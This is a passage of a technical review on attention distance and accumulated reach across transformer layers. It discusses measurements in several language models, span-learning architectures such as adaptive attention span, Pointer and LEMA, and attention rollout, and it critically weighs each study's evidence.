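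Distant function words receive more attention than all tokens 17–64 positions back, but add at most 0.14 points. Most of this attention comes from heads in layer 0, and Oskin believes it works much like an attention sink. It makes up about half of the attention that is certainly far. Including it in a mean distance would make layer 0 look more long-range than its contribution to the forecast suggests.

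The 16 heads that read distant content, which Oskin calls reader heads, are the clear exception. Thirteen were chosen on both halves of the novels, and all thirteen are in layers 15 to 22, around and just above the middle of the network. Their rule applied at 20% of positions in the first test and was right 47% of the time. In the second test, it applied at 10% of positions and was right 62% of the time.

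Reader heads do more than find the longest repeated phrase. In one example from the novels, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" by attending to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin compared the heads with a rule that picks the occurrence whose preceding words best match the current ones. In about 80% of the cases where the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the occurrence they selected shared no preceding token with the query, so they had apparently identified the same scene or person by some other means.

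The occurrences chosen in these cases were often close, with a median distance of 72 tokens in the first test and 127 in the second. In the closest tenth of cases, the distance was at most 13 tokens in the first test and 17 in the second. A reader head's distance depends largely on where the text last mentioned the relevant thing. The same model could therefore have a longer attention distance on a novel with many scattered characters than on one that stays with a single conversation.

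### Why the reader heads are in the middle layers

Part of the explanation may be that a reader head depends on earlier layers. To recognise a distant passage, it needs keys that contain some information about the surrounding words. Oskin traced the source of this information by analysing the model's weights. Of 248 heads that rely on it, 167 receive their strongest input from heads in layers 0 and 1. Those shallow heads put an average of 0.49 of their attention on the previous token, compared with 0.018 for heads in general. They appear to record each token's neighbours, and deeper heads can then use that record to find the passage.

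This explains why reader heads cannot all be at the bottom of the network, but not why they begin around layer 15 instead of layer 5. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) offers a broader explanation for a similar pattern in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. A small minority of their heads scored highly on retrieving distant tokens, and almost all of these were in the second half of the layers. According to the paper, token representations are still changing in the early layers and only later become stable and rich enough for reliable matching. This explanation is plausible, but the distribution of heads alone does not establish it.

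Two further results from Mistral-7B point to the middle and upper layers. When the model retrieved a code planted far back in a document, attention to the distant text peaked in layer 15. Of the 40 heads whose attended positions best predicted the next token, 37 were in layers 15 to 22 or 25 to 31.

Oskin did not disable any heads in the census, so the forecasting test shows that reader heads attend to informative places, but not that the model's predictions depend on them. The shares of attention to distant content are spread evenly across the layers, but the test shows that the part of this attention that helps forecast the next word comes mainly from one stretch of layers.

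### Observations on much longer inputs

Yao Fu (2024) examined LLaMA-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2 adapted to long texts, with a "needle in a haystack" prompt. The prompt was a 100,000-token document with one sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco hidden in the middle, and the model had to complete that sentence when given its beginning. Attention in the two lowest layers (0 and 1) and the highest (31) looked quite different from attention in the layers between. In layers 0 and 1 it was mostly uniform. For a query at the end of such a document, uniform attention has a mean distance of about 50,000 tokens, so these two layers did not attend mainly to nearby tokens.

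*PyramidKV* (2024) describes a similar start in a question-answering example with several documents. Attention was close to uniform in layer 0, stayed mostly within the same document in layers 6 to 18, and concentrated on a few tokens in layers 24 and 30. This is nearly the reverse of local-to-global processing. The paper interprets these few tokens as places where the model has collected the essential information. However, heavy attention to a few tokens is also typical of sinks, and the pattern alone does not distinguish between the two.

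Both studies describe attention patterns for particular prompts, so they are less reliable than averages over many texts. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, calculated mean distances from a larger sample. They used 25 transcripts per domain of Qwen3-235B, a 94-layer model, working as an agent on tasks such as coding and web search. In each transcript, they selected the sentences in which the model reasoned about what to do. For every head, they averaged the attention from each of these sentences, kept the 128 tokens with the highest weights, and calculated the weighted distance to those tokens.

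Most heads in most layers attended to distant tokens, except in some early layers and around layer 70. Long distances therefore begin low in the network and do not rise gradually towards the output. The procedure somewhat favours this result because it does not remove attention sinks. A sink at the start of a long transcript would almost certainly be among the 128 tokens counted and add a very long distance. The 128-token limit also discards attention that a head spreads thinly over thousands of other tokens.

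### Similarity between outputs in BERT

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, measured distance differently. They studied a twelve-layer BERT model, which reads text in both directions, using inputs of 128 tokens. For each head, they took the dot product of the output vectors for every pair of tokens and recorded how far apart the most similar pairs were.

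In layer 1, the similar pairs were spread almost randomly over all distances. In layer 6, nearly all of them were very close together, and in layer 11, the last, they were slightly further apart but still mostly close. The attention weights followed a related pattern. They were dispersed in the early layers, stayed near the query in the middle layers, and fell mainly on full stops and commas in the last layers.

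Halevi and colleagues' method measures distances between tokens with similar outputs, which are not the same as attention distances. Two tokens have similar outputs if they attend to similar content, even when neither attends to the other. If tokens 10 and 90 both put nearly all their weight on the same full stop, their outputs are almost identical, and the method would record a connection of 80 tokens. The dot product also grows with the length of the vectors, so a pair can score highly because its outputs are large.

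Halevi and colleagues also point out that all heads but one in layer 11 had an average distance below 50 tokens. This is weak evidence of a short range, because two different positions chosen at random in a 128-token text are 43 tokens apart on average. The strong peak at short distances is better evidence. The exception, head 8, connected identical words across the whole text, much like the GPT-2 head that Vig and Belinkov found in layer 5.

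### Why the profiles differ

The studies agree most about the shallowest layers, which usually have some broad attention. It appears in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B-80K, in the lowest layer that *PyramidKV* examined, and in the layer-0 heads of Mistral-7B that attend to distant function words. Long attention distances in these layers don't imply a sophisticated use of context. In layer 0, each token's residual stream still represents only that token, so a head that attends evenly to all tokens obtains little more than an average of the words in the text.

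Findings about the rest of the network are less consistent. The studies differ in several respects at once, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes.

#### Input length

Every connection Vig and Belinkov could measure in a sentence of average length would count as local in Oskin's census. GPT-2's deep layers could attend several tokens further than its middle layers without changing the census shares. The two results would therefore be compatible even if they came from the same model.

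Text length can also change how local a head appears. Suppose a head gives each of the ten nearest tokens ten times the weight of any other token. In a text of 20 tokens, the nearest ten receive 91% of the attention and the head looks local. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the many other tokens reduce that share to 0.1% and the head looks uniform. This may be why Xiao and colleagues saw mostly local attention in the lowest two layers of Llama-2-7B on short sentences, while Fu saw mostly uniform attention in the same layers of the long-context version. The additional training on long texts is another possible cause of the difference.

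#### Treatment of sinks

Vig and Belinkov removed only the first token, Oskin removed many more, and Li and colleagues don't mention removing any. In GPT-2, the lowest layers put little weight on the first token, so removing it mainly changes the results for the layers above.

Oskin's finding that the mix hardly changes with depth applies only to the attention left after this removal. If distant content words receive 18% of that remainder in two layers, they receive about 3% of all attention in a layer where sinks receive 84%, as in layer 2, but about 11% where sinks receive 37%. Measured as shares of all attention, the mix would vary much more with depth.

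#### Model

Dangal and Shakya used the same procedure to measure entropy, rather than distance, in several models and found different patterns across depth. In OPT-1.3B, entropy fell steadily from 3.91 in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it dropped to 0.91 in layer 3, rose to a peak of 2.25 in layer 8, and followed a W shape overall. The two models differ in depth, training data and position encoding, so the comparison does not show which of these matters, but it makes a single profile for all transformers unlikely.

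#### Averaging over heads

A few long-range heads can barely change a layer's average attention distance. For example, if a layer has 32 heads that normally read 20 tokens back, and two of them read 1,000 tokens back at one query in ten, the layer's mean distance rises only from 20 to about 26. That layer might still be the one that retrieves a character's name from an earlier scene. Studies that select heads for their ability to retrieve, such as *Full Attention Strikes Back*, therefore find strong differences between layers where an average over all heads may show almost none.

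#### Task

Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, showed that the profile can change even when the model, text and measure stay the same. For each query, they called a head local if at least 60% of its attention went to the first 16 tokens or the latest 112, and long-context otherwise, so sinks at the start of the text counted as local. Some heads were local for almost every query, but others switched between local and long-context between queries.

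Researchers gave Llama 3-8B tasks of about 8,000 tokens from RULER, a benchmark that tests the use of long texts, and found long-context heads in all layers. They then replaced only the question in one question-answering task with a request to describe large language models in a few sentences, which the model could do without the text. The first layer still attended to the whole context, but the heads in all the other layers were almost always local. Measurements on ordinary prose, where many words are predictable from the last few, may therefore underestimate how far the deeper layers attend when a task requires it.

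## Networks in which each token or head selects its own range

In an ordinary transformer, researchers must estimate a layer's range from its attention weights, and the result depends on how they handle attention sinks, set thresholds and compute averages. A few architectures make the range explicit. In some, each head has a window of its own length. In others, each token reads from a single position, so its distance is a whole number that needs no averaging.

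### Adaptive attention span

In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) gave every head a window whose length changes during training. They had seen one head in a standard character-level transformer attend to recent characters while another spread its attention evenly over everything available, so giving both heads the same long window wastes computation.

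Each head has a parameter $z$ for the length of its window. A character at distance $x$ from the query gets the mask value

$$m_z(x)=\min\left[\max\left[\frac{R+z-x}{R},\,0\right],\,1\right]$$

with $R=32$. The mask is 1 up to distance $z$, falls in a straight line over the next 32 characters, and is 0 beyond that. If $z$ is 100, the value is 1 for a character 100 back, 0.5 for one 116 back, and 0 from 132 onwards. The head multiplies the exponential of each score by this value before dividing by the sum:

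$$\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{m_z(i-j)\,\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{m<i}m_z(i-m)\,\exp(s_{i,m})}$$

The weights still sum to one, but characters outside the window get exactly zero. The sloping edge makes $z$ trainable because a slightly larger $z$ slightly raises the weights on the characters at the edge. If the edge were sharp, a tiny change in $z$ would usually leave the weights unchanged, so gradient descent could not adjust $z$.

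Training also includes a penalty on length. The quantity it minimises is

$$L=-\log P(w_1,\ldots,w_T)+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_i z_i$$

where the first term is the prediction error, $M$ is the number of heads per layer and $\lambda$ is usually $2\times10^{-6}$. With eight heads per layer, a span of 4,000 characters adds 0.001 to the loss, so it pays off only if it lowers the prediction error by more than that. All heads start with $z=0$.

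### Learned spans by layer

Sukhbaatar and colleagues published the final span of every head in a 12-layer network with a maximum span of 4,096 characters. All heads in the lowest five layers had the shortest possible span, 32 characters. A few heads in deeper layers had spans of several thousand characters. Spans tended to increase with depth, but not steadily.

Long spans were rare. In a similar network with a limit of 8,192 characters, the average span over all 96 heads was 314. The average would be about the same, 322, if four heads had spans of 7,000 and the other 92 had the minimum, so the average is a poor guide to a typical head's span. Despite its short average span, the network needed only 1.11 bits per character to encode the test text, compared with 1.18 for an earlier 12-layer transformer with a fixed window of 512.

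These results are stronger evidence than a distance profile, because a low average distance only shows where most of a layer's attention went. The heads in these five layers could not attend to anything more than 32 characters back, and the network still predicted well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that the lower layers do not really need a long span in this task.

The qualification matters because the network read characters rather than tokens. Thirty-two characters are five or six words, or roughly seven tokens in a current language model. The lowest layers of a character-level network probably use much of their capacity to assemble letters into words, which a tokeniser has largely done already for a token-based network. A token-based network might therefore have fewer layers with such short spans.

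A minimal span can also mean that training failed to find a longer one that would have helped. The mask changes with $z$ only in its sloping part, so when a head's span starts at zero, only characters up to 32 back can provide a training signal to lengthen it. If the useful text is 500 characters back and nothing closer helps, no signal pushes the span to grow. A long span is only an upper limit on how far back a head attends, so a head with a window of 4,000 characters may still put nearly all its weight on the last ten.

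In a variant with a dynamic span, each head calculates its window from the current character. With a limit of 1,024, this network predicted as well as the one with learned but fixed windows, and its average span was 149 characters, compared with 123. The span increased at the beginning of words and inside compounds, for example just before the "l" in "overlook", where the preceding letters allow many continuations.

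Two designs from August 2026 develop these ideas. *Asymmetric Attention Heads* (2026) describes a controller that assigns each head one of several windows, using statistics of the head's queries, keys and values together with the entropy and output size of its recent attention. In *LoGo* (2026), each token attends either to a fixed local window or to the whole preceding text. The network makes this choice separately in each layer, and it applies to all heads in that layer. The network learns which tokens get global attention, but the designers set a target for the share of such tokens in each layer, so a plot of that share against depth would mostly reproduce their settings.

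### How Pointer selects a position

Pointer, which Zixi Li published in August 2025, replaces the weighted average of attention with a single selection. In each layer $\ell$, the token at position $i$ selects the position with the highest score:

$$p_i^{(\ell)}=\arg\max_j\,\text{Score}\left(h_i^{(\ell)},\,h_j^{(\ell)},\,p_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ and $h_j^{(\ell)}$ are the vectors of the two tokens, and $p_i^{(\ell-1)}$ is the position that token $i$ selected in the previous layer. The network turns that position into a vector and adds it to the token's representation, so each selection can depend on the previous one. Li calls this pointer chaining. Suppose the token at position 300 selects position 290 in layer 0. In layer 1, 290 is one of the inputs to its next selection, which might be position 120. The hop distance in layer 1 is then 180, counted from position 300. A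 token may also select itself, which gives a distance of zero.

Taking the maximum creates a problem for training, since a small change in the scores usually leaves the selection as it was. Pointer therefore uses a method called Gumbel-Softmax while it trains. It adds a random number $g_{i,j}$ to each score, divides by a temperature $\tau$ and applies softmax:

$$\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\left((s_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/\tau\right)}{\sum_m\exp\left((s_{i,m}+g_{i,m})/\tau\right)}$$

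The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each position has the highest score after the noise is added with exactly the probability that softmax would assign to its original score. If two positions have original scores of 1 and 0, the first ends up with the higher noisy score 73% of the time. The temperature controls how much of the weight goes to the position with the highest noisy score. If the noisy scores are also 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1.

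After training, the network drops the noise and takes only the top-scoring position. In the *Pointer-Mini* model card, which names Li as the contact, OzTianlu gives a temperature of 1.0 in the example settings and recommends lowering it as training proceeds. If the temperature stays high, the network learns with blends of several positions, and the hop distance records only the distance to the most heavily weighted one.

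The example network is small, with six layers and 3.2 million parameters, about a fortieth of the size of GPT-2 small.

### Pointer's hop distances

The model card lists layers 0 to 2 as shallow and layers 3 to 5 as deep. In the trained network, hops averaged about 47 to 58 tokens in the shallow layers. Across all layers, the averages ranged from 47 to 183 tokens, compared with 45 to 106 in an untrained baseline. The longest single hop in the trained network was 483 tokens.

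Li interprets these figures as showing that gradient-based learning produces a hierarchy, with local patterns in the shallow layers and long-range connections in the deep ones. According to the model card, clusters of short hops capture phrases, and long hops connect distant parts of the text.

The comparable figures for the shallow and deep layers are their average hops, which differ by a factor of about four. The usual summary of the result instead compares an average for the shallow layers, "about 47–58 tokens", with a maximum for the deep ones, "up to 483". Both numbers could describe the same layer. If the average hop in a text of 512 tokens is 50, the hops add up to 25,600 tokens, and a single hop of 483 is only 2% of that total.

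Li also doesn't state how long the texts in this analysis were, and the interpretation depends heavily on their length. The example settings allow up to 2,048 tokens. The table compares the reported distances with those expected from uniform random selection at two possible lengths. It gives the expected distances both with and without a causal mask, because the selection rule as written doesn't exclude later positions.

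| | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform expectation, causal mask | 128 | 512 |
| Uniform expectation, no mask | 171 | 683 |
| Shallow-layer averages (47–58), relative to the causal expectation | 37–45% | 9–11% |
| Longest layer average (183), relative to the causal expectation | 143% | 36% |
| Expected random hops of 483 tokens or more per layer, no mask | 1.7 | about 1,200 |

At 512 tokens, the shallow layers favour nearby text. The layer with the longest average connection distance is somewhat above what random selection would produce, but only 7% above it without a mask. A layer that had learned nothing about which tokens to select would also have an average close to that of random selection.

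If the sequences were 2,048 tokens long, even the layer with the longest average hop would be strongly local. The longest hop in the whole trained network was 483 tokens, while random selection would produce more than a thousand hops at least that long in a single layer. Half of the network would then be local and the other half slightly less so, with no layer connecting the text as a whole.

According to Li, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Comparing every position with every other takes $N^2$ scores, so linear growth would require each token to score only a shortlist of candidates. Neither Li's post nor the model card explains how the network would select the shortlist. If it consisted mainly of nearby positions, short hops would be built into the architecture, and neither uniform expectation would apply as a standard of comparison.

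### The untrained Pointer network

The trained shallow layers have average hops of 47 to 58 tokens, within the untrained range of 45 to 106. A Pointer layer can therefore have a short range without training, and the local half of the hierarchy may have been there from the start. Only averages above 106 fall outside the untrained range, so these figures are at most evidence that training lengthened the hops in one or more layers.

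The untrained averages are also surprisingly short. A text that contains a hop of 483 tokens has at least 484 tokens, so its uniform expectation is at least 121 tokens with a causal mask and 161 without one. If both measurements used the same texts, every untrained layer averaged less than the uniform expectation, whatever the exact length of the texts. Random weights alone do not explain this, because random scores that ignore position would give distances close to the expectation.

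Several features of the network could produce short hops. A token's vector tends to match itself better than it matches other tokens, so many tokens may have selected themselves. The code may also favor nearby positions. *Community Call* (lizixi-0x2F, 2025) describes code released under the name Pointer a few days before Li's paper. That code includes ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance, and lets each token select the top $k$ positions, with $k=2$ in the example. Li's paper does not say whether the network in the hop analysis kept either feature. A fixed distance bias could account for short hops in general, but it would not by itself make deep layers differ from shallow ones.

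The comparison includes no repeated runs. The layers' averages differ by up to 61 tokens before any training, and another random start might give a wider or narrower range. The order of the layers is also limited evidence. Even if depth made no difference, all three deep layers would have longer averages than all three shallow ones in one network out of twenty by chance. Distinguishing a learned hierarchy from a chance ordering would require several trained networks, each compared with its own starting weights.

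### Pointer's accuracy on copying

Long hops are useful only if the network can do something with what it reads. Li tested this with a copying task, in which the network has to reproduce material from 512 to 2,048 tokens earlier. The published accuracies contradict each other:

| Distance (tokens) | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer, model card | 4.38% | 5.50% | 5.38% | 5.25% |
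| Ordinary transformer, model card | 5.38% | 4.25% | 4.88% | 4.75% |
| Pointer, Li's post | 98.38% | 97.50% | 96.38% | 95.25% |
| Ordinary transformer, Li's post | 99.38% | 94.25% | 94.88% | 94.75% |

The abstract puts accuracy above 95%, and Li repeats it in the post of 7 August 2025. The paper's results table has values of about 5%, and the later model card repeats them. The low figures are not error rates, since an error rate of 4.38% would mean an accuracy of 95.62%, not 98.38%. All eight figures in the post have the same decimals as those in the model card, so the higher figures are unlikely to come from a second, more successful experiment.

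The reported training loss fits the low accuracy figures better. OzTianlu reports that it fell from 3.13 to 2.99 across the distances. A loss of 2.99 corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, which would be right about 5% of the time. High accuracy would be compatible with this loss only if the loss also covered many tokens that the network could not predict.

If the figures near 5% are correct, neither network learned to copy. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.125%, as it would be with 800 test predictions. Results would then vary by about 0.8 percentage points through chance alone, so the differences between Pointer and the ordinary transformer are not evidence that either is better. The longest reported hop is also shorter than the shortest copying distance, so no single hop of the observed lengths could have connected the copy with its original.

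Pointer's long hops may still be useful for other purposes, but after this failure no behavioural evidence supports Li's interpretation. The model card's evidence comes only from synthetic copying tasks. According to the card, the weights are not available, so other researchers cannot repeat the hop analysis on the trained network.

### Latest exact match attention

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (LEMA) also restricts each head to one position per token, but selects that position by a strict rule. A head keeps only the signs of the numbers in its queries and keys, so each becomes a code of plus and minus ones, 64 of them in the main models. The head then reads from the latest earlier position whose key is identical to the query:

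$$\text{output}_i=v_{m_i},\qquad m_i=\text{the largest }j<i\text{ with }q_i=k_j$$

If no earlier key matches, the output is zero, so the head does not need an attention sink and its hop distances need no correction for one.

The distance $i-m_i$ depends on how recently the matching code occurred. If a head gives every token the same key and its queries match it, it always reads the previous token. If its queries and keys are random draws from ten codes, it reads ten tokens back on average, and with a thousand codes it reads a thousand back, if the text is long enough. A head can therefore have a long range only if it distinguishes many kinds of token or context.

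In a 309-million-parameter model with 8-digit codes, heads had used an average of only 51 different keys each after 16,000 tokens, compared with 872 for 64-digit codes. The 8-digit model's accuracy at recalling repeated phrases also fell the most with distance.

### A division of work in two layers

The clearest example of a local layer followed by a long-range one is a LEMA network with two layers of one head each. It reads $n$ pairs of tokens, then a separator, and then the first token of every pair in random order. For each token after the separator, it has to output the other token in its pair.

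1. In layer 0, the second token of each pair reads the token directly before it, so its vector now contains both members of the pair.
2. In layer 1, when a first token appears again after the separator, its query matches the key of its partner, and the head retrieves the partner from there.

In layer 0, every relevant hop is one token long. In layer 1, the average hop is about $1.5n$ tokens for $n$ pairs. Brösamle, who developed LEMA, trained the network only on sequences of eight pairs (25 tokens), where the layer 1 average is 12.5 tokens. With 4,096 pairs, the average is about 6,100 tokens, and the same weights had an accuracy above 99% in all three training runs.

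The two layers specialise here. The short hop in layer 0 prepares the key that makes the long hop in layer 1 possible, much like the shallow previous-token heads that Oskin traced in Mistral-7B. The long range in layer 1 grows almost 500-fold as the text gets longer, so it is not a fixed property of that layer.

Ordinary transformers trained on this task used the same two steps, but less exclusively. With 4,096 pairs, the second token of a pair put 51% to 100% of its layer 0 attention on the token before it, depending on the training run. In layer 1, 69% to 93% of attention went to the correct partner. All of these transformers solved the task almost perfectly, but their average distances would have included much attention outside the two steps.

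### Hop distances in the 834-million-parameter model

Brösamle also trained LEMA models on web documents. The largest has 24 heads in each of its 24 layers. The distance measurements cover eight held-out texts of 16,384 tokens each and show, for every head, how often a query finds a match and how far back the match is.

Most heads read mostly from short distances. Long-range heads exist at several depths but are more common in the deeper layers, which does not imply that a typical head in a deep layer reads from far away. The result is a separate distribution for each head, without a layer average.

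The uniform expectation is not a suitable standard for these distances, because the rule always prefers the latest match. The training method adds a further preference for nearby text. Exact matching can't be trained directly, so Brösamle starts with a softer version. The head moves backwards from the query, and each position takes a fraction of the attention still available:

$$w_{i,j}=g_{i,j}\prod_{l=j+1}^{i-1}(1-g_{i,l}),\qquad g_{i,j}=\sigma\left(\alpha(q_i\cdot k_j-c)\right)$$

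The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the three latest positions have fractions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they get weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.405. During training, the threshold $c$ rises from 0 to 63 and the sharpness $\alpha$ from 0.125 to 10. An exact match scores 64 and a code with one wrong sign scores 62, so by the end of training only exact matches get a fraction close to 1.

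At the start of training, when the threshold is zero, unrelated queries and keys give fractions that average one half. The previous token then gets about half of the attention, and each earlier token gets about half as much as the one after it, so the mean distance is about two tokens. Under uniform attention, the mean in a 2,048-token training text would be 512. The many short-range heads in the finished model may partly reflect this starting point, but it should be similar in all layers, so it does not explain why long-range heads are more common in the deeper ones.

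Another feature of the architecture might explain the trend. LEMA has no position encoding, so keys in layer 0 depend only on the token itself, and the distance there depends on when a token with the same code last appeared. Deeper layers can build keys from combinations of tokens, which recur less often. When a rarer key does have a match, the match will usually be further back. This explanation is plausible, but Brösamle did not test it.

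The 56 heads never find a match because of a fault in training. In an experiment with a 77-million-parameter model that used exact matching from the first step, no query ever matched a key, and the model learned without any attention. Starting with the softer version of matching avoids this for most heads, but evidently not all.

### Recall over long distances

Unlike Pointer, the largest LEMA model can use distant text. Brösamle looked for rare two-token phrases that occur twice in a document and measured how well the model predicted the second token of the later occurrence. For the 740 cases in which the two occurrences were 8,000 to 16,000 tokens apart, the loss was 2.1 lower than when random tokens replaced the earlier occurrence, so the original phrase made the correct token about eight times as likely. For gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network, the loss was only 0.7 lower, which made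 the correct token about twice as likely. Ordinary transformers did better than both.

In a retrieval test with a seven-digit number hidden in filler, the model's accuracy was 93% at 2,000 tokens and 89% at 64,000. The filler repeats the same few sentences, and after 21 repetitions the model's stored keys and values no longer change. Further filler therefore does not make the task harder, so the result at 64,000 tokens is less impressive than it sounds.

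*Latest Exact Match Attention* does not report switching off individual layers or heads of the language model, so its measurements do not establish that the deep long-range heads are responsible for this recall, though they are the obvious candidates. The model predicts text only about as well as an ordinary transformer with 55% of its parameters, so stronger models may have a different distance profile.

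A model can get better at prediction without getting better at using distant text. When Brösamle trained the 77-million-parameter LEMA model on five times as many tokens, its overall loss fell by 0.09, but its recall of repeated phrases got worse at every distance.

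## How reach accumulates across layers

A head reads from vectors that earlier layers have updated, so the information it picks up may come from much further back than the token it attends to. Attention distance measures only the last connection in this chain. Accumulated reach is the distance information can travel through all layers up to a given one, and it can be many times longer than any single connection.

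### Short connections that add up

If each head can read at most $w$ tokens back, $L$ layers can carry information up to about $L\times w$ tokens. With a window of 100 tokens, for example, the token at position 200 can read position 100 in layer 0. In layer 1, position 300 reads position 200, whose vector now holds something from position 100, and in layer 2, position 400 reads position 300. Information from position 100 has then travelled 300 tokens, although every connection was only 100 long. The network's accumulated reach grows by about $w$ with every layer, even though its distance profile never rises above $w$.

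Mean attention distance can fall with depth because a deep head can also pick up a summary of distant text from an adjacent token. The residual stream passes on what a token has already received, so accumulated reach cannot fall. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, use this layer-by-layer movement of information to justify an attention window that shrinks with depth.

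### Attention rollout

The product $L\times w$ only gives an upper limit. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to estimate how much of each input token ends up in each later vector. For every layer, rollout averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $W_\ell$, averages that with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results through the stack:

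$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R_\ell=A_\ell A_{\ell-1}\cdots A_0$$

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, so each token keeps half of what it had and takes the other half from the tokens it attends to. Row $i$ of $R_\ell$ gives each input token's share of token $i$ after layer $\ell$.

In a two-layer example with three tokens, the second and third tokens put all their attention on the previous token in both layers. The first token can attend only to itself.

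$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad R_1=AA=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.75&0.25&0\\0.25&0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 0, half of the second token comes from the first. In layer 1, half of the third token comes from the second. By the last row, a quarter of the third token therefore comes from the first, although the third token doesn't attend to the first in either layer.

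Rollout uses only attention weights. As Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, it leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward layers. This matters most for attention sinks, because rollout counts their full weight even when they add almost nothing to the tokens that attend to them. If every later token puts 80% of its attention on the first token in every layer, rollout attributes 40% of each later token to the first one after one layer and more than 99% after ten.

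Even without a sink, the causal mask shifts the result in the same direction. If the example above had ten layers instead of two, 98.9% of the third token would come from the first, because the first token can attend only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked with networks without a mask, warned that rollout favours the first tokens in causal models and advised researchers to normalise first for how much text each position can access.

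The rows of the rollout matrix can also become nearly identical. Biccari and colleagues measure this as half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows, which is 1 for rows with no overlap and 0 for identical ones. In the example, this measure is 1 after one layer, 0.75 after two and about 0.01 after ten. It also fell with depth in the researchers' own networks, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. Once the rows are alike, a token's average rollout distance depends almost entirely on its position in the text. The researchers stress that this convergence is not evidence of learning, although trained and untrained networks converged to different profiles.

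Despite these problems, rollout can be a better guide than raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and correlated these changes with the attention weights:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
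|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In the first layer, attention weights indicated fairly well which words mattered. In higher layers they indicated very little, while rollout improved with depth. Rollout's advantage almost disappeared in a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, where Abnar and Zuidema found that neither measure's correlation with input gradients exceeded 0.13.

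### How much information arrives

Information can travel the full $L\times w$ tokens only if it moves through a connection of maximum length in every layer. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over its window, and each layer replaces half of the token's content, as rollout assumes. Six layers can then reach six windows back, but only about one part in 46,000 of a token's content comes from the furthest of those windows.

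Convolutional networks have a similar gap between possible and actual reach. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that only a fraction of a unit's theoretical receptive field has a real influence on it. For transformers, MIT HAN Lab argues in *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* that the effective reach of stacked windows stays on the order of a single window, however many layers there are. The lab attributes this to the dilution of information at each layer and to residual connections, which make distant contributions decay exponentially.

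### PowerAttention

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PowerAttention*, compared theoretical reach with what a language model can retrieve. They restricted attention in Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, to ten blocks of 256 tokens per query. In the sliding-window version, these were the nine most recent blocks and the first block of the text. In PowerAttention, they were the five most recent blocks, the first block, and four more at distances that are powers of two. Any distance is a sum of powers of two, so a few layers can cover it, as when three connections of 8, 4 and 1 blocks span 13 blocks. In the idealised pattern, accumulated reach doubles with every layer, while a sliding window's grows by a fixed amount.

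The test texts had 32,000 tokens, or 128 blocks, with a string of digits hidden at varying positions. For each pattern, Chen and colleagues calculated which blocks the end of the text could reach in $k$ steps and counted how many of the strings hidden in those blocks the model reproduced. The sliding window covers 10 blocks in one step, 50 in six and all 128 in 16, so 28 layers should be more than enough to cover the whole text.

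Even after training on string retrieval, the sliding-window model worked well only in texts of up to about 12,000 tokens. In texts of 32,000 tokens, it could not retrieve strings from the first half. Chen and colleagues estimate that information fades almost completely after about six layers, which fits this limit because six windows of roughly 2,000 tokens span about 12,000. PowerAttention covers the whole text within six steps, and its model retrieved strings from all parts of the text. For both patterns, retrieval closely matched the calculated reach up to about six steps.

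The number of steps in this comparison is calculated from the attention pattern, not measured at each layer. A string three steps away could have moved in any three of the 28 layers. Retrieving one conspicuous string is also a special case, and the longer reach did not improve ordinary prediction. On books of 32,000 tokens, perplexity was 9.97 with the sliding window and 10.00 with PowerAttention. Full attention did better, at 9.42.

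In a separate experiment with 16,000-token texts, Chen and colleagues hid one of six words near the beginning and trained a classifier on each of 64 blocks in each of the 28 layers to identify it. In the original model with full attention, information about the word stayed near its position in the early layers, then spread gradually to later blocks in deeper layers. It spread at a steady rate with a sliding window and in jumps with PowerAttention.

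With full attention, every block could read the word directly in layer 0. Chen and colleagues infer from the gradual spread that heads also collect the word from neighbouring tokens that already hold it. However, later blocks might instead read the original token directly, but only in deeper layers. The classifiers cannot distinguish these two routes.

### A relay through the middle layers

In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (September 2026), Jin, Deng and Wang measured attention distance and accumulated progress in the same layers. They gave models short programs with chains of assignments, such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and had them name the word that the last variable stands for. Each program mixes at least two chains, so the model must work out which chain the variable belongs to.

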